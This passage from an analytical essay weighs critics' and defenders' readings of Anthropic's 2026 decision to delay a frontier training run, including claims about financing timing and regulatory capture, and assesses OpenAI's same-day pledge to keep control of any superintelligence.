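Tech Trenches makes the fullest case against taking the delay at face value. Only Anthropic knows the dates, decides when its security is good enough, and draws the line between capability research and safety research. Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came around the time of a product launch or a financing event, but acknowledges that this does not prove anyone timed them.

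The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so many launches and financing events. Between the two pacing essays, it released Opus 5.5, published its prospectus, released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and listed its shares. A date picked at random from those 80 days has about an 86% chance of falling within 11 days of at least one of these events. An essay intended to raise money would also have been more useful before November 19, when Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares, than after it. But Anthropic's employees and founders still benefit from a higher share price.

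Other critics think Anthropic's real goal is regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that incumbents would write the rules for frontier labs and shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches similarly argued that a newly listed company can easily pay for government tests and a 60-to-90-day wait, while a smaller lab trying to reach the frontier has far less money for them. Karpf (2026) had observed in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

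The strongest reply is that these advantages come from a law that slows everyone, whereas Anthropic delayed its own run without waiting for its rivals. A lab that wants to preserve its lead would try to slow the whole field, since slowing down alone would shrink that lead. The delay also differs from the summer's promises, which required no sacrifice unless others joined in. A critic can answer that six weeks is a small sacrifice for credibility in Congress. That is possible, but only if Anthropic expected a good deal from a bill that had no sponsor. Amodei's proposals were also stricter in places than the leaked draft. He now wanted federal law to let states go further in most areas, which could mean that Calvin and others had persuaded him or that he was more generous in public than in private.

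Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project criticized Anthropic from the other direction in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He welcomed Amodei's essay but thought that reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. A six-week delay is trivial by that standard. But Amodei says he believes careful companies can make the risks very small, and someone who sincerely believes this would choose a much shorter delay than Lifland would. The length of the delay is therefore evidence of both how dangerous Amodei thinks AI is and how much he cares about safety.

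### OpenAI's statement the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published "People must remain in control of the future", signed by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

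Keeping this commitment would be a huge sacrifice if OpenAI ever had to choose between control and superintelligence, but OpenAI gave up nothing by making it in November 2026, because it did not say it had a superintelligence to withhold. The commitment also included no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement. A lab that didn't care about harm could have signed the same statement and argued later that it was still in control. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier is much better evidence of its motives, even though it also had commercial reasons to cancel.

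Anthropic's announcement may have put pressure on OpenAI, as Amodei's "race to the top" would predict, or OpenAI may have planned its statement for November 30 long before because it was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. If OpenAI was responding to pressure, it did so with a promise about the distant future, which required much less sacrifice than delaying a training run of its own.
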